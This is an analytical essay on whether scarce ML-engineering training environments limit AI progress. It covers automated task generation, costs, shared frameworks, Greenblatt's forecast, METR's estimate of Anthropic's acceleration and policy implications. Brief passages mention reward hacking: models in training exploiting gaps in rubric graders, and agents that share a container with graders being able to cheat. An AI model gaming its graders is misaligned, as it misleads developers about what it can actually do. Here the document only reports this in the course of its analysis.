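Xiaomi released about 7,000 tasks in four fields, along with a small model that had learned by imitating MiMo. After reinforcement learning on these tasks, the small model scored higher on all 11 tests that Xiaomi reports. For example, its score rose from 37.1% to 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 61.1% to 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that a largely automated system can make useful tasks, but Xiaomi didn't compare them with tasks made by human experts, so the results don't show whether they are as good. Although it had this system, Xiaomi also licensed tasks from commercial suppliers for its full-size models.

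Xiaomi's training material was 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following long contexts. It had no category for ML engineering, where steps 4 and 5 would also work less well. An auditing agent can detect that a program returns the wrong answer, but it may miss that a classifier's high accuracy comes from leaked test data. And a training run seldom gives exactly the same result eight times, so someone has to decide how much variation is acceptable.

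Other developers have built similar systems for software. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. An automated system works out how to install each project, finds the command that runs its tests, and writes code to read the results. The bugs, fixes and most of the tests come from people's ordinary work. ML projects leave fewer such records. Companies rarely publish the private data behind a bad model, and when an engineer fixes a silent bug in a training program, there may be no test that failed before the fix and passes after it.

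### Puzzles that are easy to check

Without a supply of human repairs, a model has to invent the problem as well. *RESYN* shows how well this can work when answers are easy to check. He et al. asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write eight puzzle environments for each of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling". Every environment is a short program that generates problems, turns them into questions and grades the answers. A language model reviewed the code and questions, sent faulty environments back for one revision, and discarded those that failed again. After a final test of the difficulty settings, 418 of the roughly 800 environments remained, and the team used them to generate 16,000 problems.

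After training on these problems, a model with seven billion weights scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, up from 65.9%. On a much harder version, its score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%.

Variety mattered more than quantity. With the number of problems fixed at 16,000, a model trained on 400 environments scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. Because 100 environments gave a lower score than 25, chance or which environments were chosen must also have affected the scores.

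The method depends on answers being easier to check than to find. In the grid puzzle described earlier, the grader uses a standard algorithm to find the cheapest path instantly, while the model has to find it by reasoning in words. Claude could therefore write reliable graders for problems that it couldn't reliably solve in words. When He and colleagues instead had Claude work out the answers in words and graded against those, the trained model reached only 68.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

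Much of this gap disappears in ML engineering, because the model in training can also run code, including any standard algorithm that solves the task. Whoever writes an ML task needs another advantage, and the most reliable one is knowing something the model doesn't, such as which fault was planted or what rule produced the data.

### Can models write machine-learning tasks?

Zhou and colleagues use the hidden-rule approach for the tiny ML tasks described earlier. Four AI agents build each task. One turns a Kaggle competition into a plan for a new task and chooses its hidden rule. Another writes a program that creates the data and trains a few simple baseline models. A third writes the grader, and the last writes the instructions. The system discards a task if the target scores are in an impossible order, or if the best target is no better than random predictions.

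This turned 60 competitions into 848 training tasks and 64 validation tasks. The tasks separate strong models from weak ones. In head-to-head comparisons on 64 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9%, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini won 25.5%. After training on the training tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in six of 22 real competitions, up from three.

*ML-AutoResearch* takes a more open approach. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics, matched them to public datasets, and wrote a baseline program and a grader for each. It then tried every task and repaired or rewrote those that produced errors. This left 555 tasks. To pass the final check, a task only had to run to the end and return a usable number. *ML-AutoResearch* also reports how GPT-5 did in up to 256 further attempts at each task.

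| Result of GPT-5's attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always improved on the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Sometimes improved on the baseline | 185 | 33.3% |
| Produced valid solutions but no improvement | 123 | 22.2% |
| Produced no valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

The developers present the last two rows, 35% of the tasks, as a sign that the collection reaches the limits of GPT-5's ability. That may be true of some tasks, but the process can't distinguish hard tasks from broken ones. For others, the baseline may already be as good as the data allows, or the grader may be faulty. The 72 tasks without a valid solution are especially suspicious, because GPT-5 had completed a trial run on each of them without an error.

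An ML task for training has to be novel, solvable and correctly graded, and current methods don't do equally well on all three.

Generated tasks can look more varied than they are. The 848 tasks by Zhou and colleagues cover subjects such as health care, shops and factories, but they come from 60 competitions. If all the tasks from one competition need much the same procedure, the collection contains at most 60 kinds of task. *ML-AutoResearch* asks for topics that aren't already on the list, which should give more variety, but its tasks still share one format, in which the model improves a working program's score on a public dataset. Neither system produces a project with a misleading notebook, or a request that leaves out much of what the engineer needs to know.

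Planting a fault is the easiest way to guarantee that a task can be solved. When Wu and colleagues insert a mistake into a working ML project, they know that undoing it will restore the result. Open research tasks have no such guarantee, since nobody knows in advance whether a better method exists. The only way to prove that one exists is to find it, and a model that can find it already has, at least sometimes, the skill the task was meant to teach.

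Grading is the hardest of the three. A hidden rule makes the right answers certain, but the datasets are so small that a mediocre program can reach a target by luck. For realistic tasks, the author has to foresee how a clever but wrong solution might look right. This is close to designing an evaluation, which METR's staff found was the work AI models did worst. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes its model's ability to construct training tasks as "far from perfect", though the company already generates tasks in bulk for general agents and for coding.

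### The cost of sorting generated tasks

Generating simple environments costs almost nothing. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that made 1,040 environments for jobs such as managing email, using $80 of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is about eight cents each, thousands of times less than a human-written task usually costs. The system checks each environment automatically and discards it if repeated attempts to generate it fail.

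For ML tasks, most of the expense would come from testing which ones are useful. Suppose a model writes tasks like the classifier problem for eight cents each, and the developer tests each with four attempts. At four GPU-hours per attempt, testing costs $40 per task. About 14% of the coding tasks that Du and colleagues tested this way had mixed results, which made them useful for training. If the same share of ML tasks were useful, each useful task would cost about $290 in GPU time before anyone had audited its grader, which is already within the range that human authors charge.

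Tiny tasks avoid this problem. The programs written for Zhou and colleagues' tasks run in about 14 seconds on average, so four attempts with 20 runs each would take less than 20 minutes of computing and cost under a dollar. Generation therefore works best for short, tidy ML problems and helps least with long, realistic ones, where the shortage matters most for Preference Model's argument.

### Shared tools

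Several free software frameworks reduce the routine work. *OpenEnv*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives every environment the same three commands to reset it, take a step and report its state. It also packs each environment into a container that can run on any suitable computer. A training program therefore doesn't need new code for every supplier's product.

Prime Intellect's framework, verifiers, separates the tasks from the scaffold (the program that organises the model's work) and from the computers that run it, so a developer can try the same tasks with a different scaffold. The framework also includes a command that runs the two basic checks on every task, one with the reference solution and one with the untouched project. Karotte, the framework that Preference Model released in October, is meant to prevent reward hacking.

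These tools make a task easier to run, share and test, but an author still has to think of it. For example, a standard command for resetting the classifier project doesn't help anyone invent a believable fault in its labels. The tools also don't fully prevent cheating. In verifiers, the agent and the grader use the same container. The framework hides the grading files until the end, but Prime Intellect calls this "mitigation, not a guarantee" and plans to move grading to a separate container.

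The frameworks may even make the shortage look smaller than it is, because they make it easy to assemble large catalogues, and a developer can have far more tasks than it uses. The *Avalon-M1* run used only 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks available.

### What is in short supply

Few public environments combine a realistic ML task, a grader there is good reason to trust, and a difficulty at which a frontier model sometimes succeeds. Simulated workplaces, coding tasks and software for running them are plentiful, and many collections meet one or two of these conditions. Kaggle competitions, for example, have sound metrics but little of the messiness of real work. The research requests in ARE-bench are realistic, but there are only 75 of them.

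A shortage of expert judgement limits the production of good environments. Agents can write the code, build the container and look for known cheats, but an expert still has to decide whether the fault is believable, whether the evidence points to it, and which results count as success. More computing power can replace some of this work, for example by running more audits, but the quality of an audit is limited by how well the auditor understands what a correct solution is.

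Raw material for environments is also scarce outside the labs. The labs may have plenty, because their employees do ML engineering every day, increasingly with AI agents that record each step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek makes coding tasks from its employees' and outside partners' sessions, and keeps those that are highly complex or that its model handles badly. Xiaomi uses its employees' requests in a similar way. A lab that did the same with its own training projects would get inherited code, vague requests and real faults with little extra effort, though it would still have to restore each project to its earlier state and write a grader.

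The premise is well supported for academic groups and smaller companies, which depend on public collections and suppliers. For the frontier labs, the evidence is indirect, because no lab has published how many ML-engineering tasks it has. These labs pay high prices and still complain about quality, which suggests a shortage, but most of the purchases that Barber and Denain describe are for coding and office work. If a lab makes its ML tasks in-house, its purchases would reveal little about whether it has enough of them.

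## Is the shortage of environments the main limit on progress?

An AI company can be short of good ML environments and still gain more from extra chips or a better pretrained model than from more environments. Preference Model assumes otherwise in its fourth premise. To test that premise, we need to know what would happen if a lab got more of one input while the others stayed the same.

### What calling something a bottleneck implies

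Let C be a lab's computing power and E its supply of good environments, in units chosen so that one unit of compute is enough to train on one unit of environments. In the strictest sense of "bottleneck", the scarcer input sets the pace:

progress = min(C, E)

If environments are scarce, doubling them doubles progress, as long as the lab has the compute to use them, while doubling compute achieves nothing. In a looser sense, each input can partly replace the other, as in

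progress = C^0.7 × E^0.3

where the exponents are only an illustration.

| Change | Environments are a strict bottleneck | Inputs partly replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Double environments | 2 times the progress | 1.23 times |
| Double compute | No change | 1.62 times |
| Double both | 2 times | 2 times |

A lab could learn which column fits by training four copies of a model, one with its usual inputs and one for each row. No lab has published such a test. In the closest experiment, by Zeng and colleagues, a small model that had stopped improving gained about seven times as much from new environments as from further training on its old problems, and the new environments took less than a third of the compute. That result resembles the strict column. But many coding tasks that a model fails in four attempts would produce a success within 64, so more compute can also make up for a lack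 of easier tasks. Which column fits probably depends on how much the model can still learn from the tasks it has.

A large rise in one input can show that another input is not a strict bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise is inconsistent with those assumptions unless much of the new code is padding or goes unused.

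Comparing compute and environments by percentage increase can also give the opposite answer from comparing them per dollar. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on compute for reinforcement learning and $10 million on environments, and the looser formula applies. Spending another $1 million on compute raises compute by 1% and progress by 0.7%. Spending it on environments raises their supply by 10% and progress by 2.9%, about four times as much, even though doubling compute would raise progress more than doubling environments.

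A lab in this position should keep moving money into environments until they take up 30% of its budget. If it spends less, either environments matter less than the formula assumes or the lab can't find more that are worth buying. Labs could therefore spend little on environments during a severe shortage, so their much higher spending on chips doesn't refute Preference Model's claim.

### Greenblatt's case against a sudden jump

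In September 2025, some people expected AI progress to speed up sharply once labs replaced their poor training environments with good ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued against this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

His main premise was that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. If so, the existing trend includes the effect of steadily improving environments, and further improvement would only continue that trend. He presented this as an expectation and gave no measurements.

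Greenblatt supported this with a general view of trends, in which steady progress is the sum of many advances, several of which look like breakthroughs to the people who make them. Without such advances, progress would slow. He counted perhaps two real breaks in the trend in about 20 years, the arrival of large-scale deep learning and, less certainly, the scaling up of pretraining.

Greenblatt then answered several objections. If labs had only recently begun to take environments seriously, they would be moving people and money from work that was nearly as valuable, so the net gain would be small. Fixing botched training runs would be worth at most a fourfold increase in effective compute, or around half a year of progress. He saw no reason to expect a sudden takeoff from AI-built environments, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones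 alone. To do that, he guessed, a model would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years.

He still thought environment quality would matter a great deal, though probably less than some other factor. A lab willing to spend $1 billion could buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each.

The best reply in the comments came from Vladimir Nesov, who pointed out that Anthropic had needed about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google more than two years. If labs take that long to master a new method, they would not train well on automatically graded tasks until 2026 or 2027, so the 2025 trend could not yet reflect the full benefit.

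Another commenter, jsd, questioned Greenblatt's estimate that the compute for a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1, far below the $7.50 that Erdil and colleagues assumed. Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many smaller tasks, and that public prices could easily be three times what compute costs a lab. He expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because they can buy more compute from an established industry but can't effectively buy many more environments in a short time. He therefore partly concedes that labs can't get as many good environments as they want.

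Greenblatt's main premise is a better argument against a jump than against the fourth premise. Environments could be the main limit even on a perfectly steady trend, if their gradual improvement sustained it. His claim that the alternatives were nearly as valuable conflicts with Preference Model's view, because it implies that no single input stands out. But that claim assumes labs move resources to wherever they help most, which is hard for fast-growing companies that don't have enough people to try every good idea.

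### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Greenblatt expected progress to continue at a fairly steady rate by default. The most detailed evidence on whether it did comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in full. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent just over 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

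METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

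When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. In the parts of model training that matter most, AI could not yet achieve much without human help, although the researchers METR interviewed saw "signs of life".

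According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the pace from rising again in the coming year. This is weaker than finding that nothing limits progress, because there is always some input that would help most if a lab had more of it. If Anthropic were short of environments but could build them as quickly as its needs grew, the shortage would not stop acceleration.

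Outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the purpose of the removals was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and METR gave no acceleration figures for individual stages of training. The public hasn't seen any data showing how much Anthropic gained from environments.

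Anthropic's documents support a speed-up of about two times. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It also reports that Anthropic thought its own central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

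### What became of the forecast

If METR is right, Greenblatt's forecast of a steady rate failed within about a year, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the spring, a Redwood Research blog post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work four times as fast.

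METR's time horizons also grew faster than he had projected. He extrapolated that models would complete half of easily checked, month-long tasks by about September 2028. If we start from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 and apply the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, models reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2027, about a year and a half earlier than he projected. The starting figure is very uncertain, so the date could move by several months.

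*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with seven months on the older trend. It attributed the faster growth largely to the scaling up of reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no slowdown. But a reader of the post noted that horizons at 80% reliability had already returned to roughly their older rate of growth, so the fast trend may be a better description of what models can do some of the time than of what they can do reliably.

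None of this shows that the people who predicted a jump from good environments were right. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Better environments may also have contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which would fit Nesov's timing, but no public evidence confirms it. AI may also have helped by building environments. Greenblatt had acknowledged that models making their own training material could make progress accelerate, though he expected the effect to build slowly.

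### Compute for experiments

Labs spend far more on compute than on environments. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. The environment contracts that Barber and Denain describe, worth six or seven figures a quarter, are small by comparison. Spending alone can't identify the bottleneck, so a better test is what happened when another input, research labour, suddenly became more plentiful.

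Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the increase in research labour it implies. Better methods speed up progress in the same way as more training compute. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute doesn't speed up, labour must be multiplied by the square of that factor, which is four to nine. Cotra settles on about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

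A tenfold increase in effective labour that only doubles progress suggests that something else is holding it back, and in Cotra's calculation the main candidate is compute. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab whose researchers suddenly had more ideas to test would give them more compute to test them. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

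software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If compute stays fixed, labour has to increase about 3.5-fold to double progress. If compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, so AI's share of the acceleration falls to 44%, from METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different budget from compute for experiments.

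Tadepalli's result depends on Anthropic getting more experimental compute at a steady price. If each doubling made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, his model would again give AI its full 80%. He also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code. One remark is weak evidence, but it comes from inside a leading lab and doesn't mention environments.

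Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks the acceleration rules out a strict compute bottleneck, because progress doubled as labour became more plentiful, even though compute growth didn't speed up. Compute could still become the limit later. If Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments grew too, Davidson's evidence is weaker than it looks.

None of these models has a separate term for environments. That omission makes sense over several years, because labs produce environments using expert labour and compute to check them, so anything that makes researchers more productive should also increase the supply. Over a few months, though, a lab has to work with the environments it already has, and these can limit its progress.

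### Pretraining and the information in a score

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, also affects how much a lab can get from its environments. If a better pretrained model raises the pass rate on a task from 0% to 5%, the lab gains a usable training task without building one. The same model makes some easy tasks useless for training, but on long ML projects, where most pass rates are low, the lab should gain more usable tasks than it loses.

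The evidence on how much pretraining contributes is mixed. Greenblatt counted pretraining, but not reinforcement learning, as a possible break in the trend, though he thought reinforcement learning had probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* attributes more of the progress to reinforcement learning, because time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 while total compute did not grow faster.

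Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. A better pretrained model could produce such a jump. But METR's estimate also includes the scores of unreleased models, which show continued acceleration. METR received separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it may know how much each contributed.

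A further limit is how little a model can learn from one score after hours of work. The information in a pass-or-fail result, in bits, is on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the pass rate. It is at most one bit, at a pass rate of 50%, and only about 0.14 bits at 2%. Sixty-four attempts at such a hard task provide about nine bits in total, even if each attempt contains half a million tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, every token of text gives the model something to predict and a correct answer to compare with.

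If the main limit is how little a model learns from each attempt, buying twice as many environments is an expensive solution, because the lab must also run twice as many attempts to use them. A method that learned more from each attempt would make all the environments a lab already owns more valuable. There is little sign that this limit holds back progress on attempts of an hour or less, but it could be severe for day-long projects, for which environments are also scarcest.

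### Judgement that no grader captures

In METR's tests, the models showed weak judgement where no program could check the answer. People who want to fix this disagree about whether it requires better graders or a different way of learning.

Progress in mathematics supports the case for better graders. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which a simple program can't check. Nesov took this as a lower bound on what models could achieve at informally graded work, and it was far above what they were then doing in practice. Some complaints about AI-written code also look fixable. METR reported in August 2025 that code that does well on automatic scoring is often unfit for production because of poor test coverage, formatting or code quality. Test coverage and formatting are easy to measure, and a good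 reviewer, human or AI, can assess much of the rest.

Greenblatt doubted that the mathematical advance would carry over to software work. He guessed that it was worth less than three months of progress there, though he thought it might help with qualities such as readable code. Proofs are also an unusually favourable case, because an expert can tell whether a proof is valid by reading it, while a research plan can fail even if every expert finds it sensible.

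One argument for continual learning is that engineers acquire judgement by seeing the consequences of their decisions, often months later and in circumstances that never recur. A model that learned continuously from its own work could do the same, and *METR Time Horizons* lists continual learning among the open problems whose solution might speed up progress. A grader that imitates experts, by contrast, captures what they approve of today, and a model in training will learn to exploit the gaps, as Mahmoud and colleagues saw with rubrics.

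Environments might cover part of the gap by replaying finished research. A lab could restore a project to the day its researchers had to choose among ten experiments, ask a model to pick one, and score the choice by what the experiment later showed. Graders could then check judgement, at least for choices that somebody has already tried. An original proposal has no recorded result, and a successful experiment may have succeeded by luck. How much research judgement graders can score therefore depends on how much of good research consists of choosing well among familiar options.

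A lab could test this by training a model to design evaluations, using a grader that imitates experts to score the designs. New experts would then rate the designs without knowing where they came from. If their ratings rose along with the grader's scores, better graders would be enough to teach this kind of judgement. If only the grader's scores rose, the model would have learned to score well without designing better evaluations.

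### Why fast progress doesn't settle the matter

Anthropic's doubled pace is easy to explain if the company has all the environments it needs. But a shortage limited to open-ended work would barely show in METR's measurement, which covers well-specified tasks. Suppose nine-tenths of an index depended on such tasks and one-tenth on research judgement. If the pace of progress doubled on the former and halved on the latter, the index would still rise 1.85 times as fast as before (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5), and an index with no open-ended tasks would not show the slowdown at all.

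The result is harder to reconcile with a strict shortage of environments for well-specified work. If the supply of environments alone determined the pace of progress on such work, that supply must have begun to grow about twice as fast in the past year. This could have happened, since AI agents now do much of the work of building and checking coding tasks. Environments would then have been a bottleneck in 2025 that AI has since eased, and Preference Model's April statement would already have been going out of date when it was written.

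Evidence from open-ended work could help distinguish between these explanations. If a lab has enough environments of every kind, its models' research judgement should improve along with their coding, unless something else limits judgement. So far the gains are uneven. This could be because there are too few environments for open-ended work, but it could equally be because nobody knows how to grade such work. In the second case, paying for more environments would not help.

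### Speeding up AI that builds AI

Relieving a real bottleneck in ML engineering would speed up AI development. Preference Model welcomes this, since its stated goal in April was to automate machine learning. Others think the current pace is already dangerous. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the gains don't compound, and thinks society could not handle that. Mowshowitz argues that the labs could choose to stop, or others could stop them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa.

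What it would take to slow AI progress depends on what limits it. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules restricting compute for research, which would work best if experiments are the main limit. If good environments were the limit, such rules would do less, and a free release of realistic ML environments could speed up every developer with enough chips to use them, including those that take the fewest precautions. Environments are also much harder to regulate than chips, because anyone can copy them.
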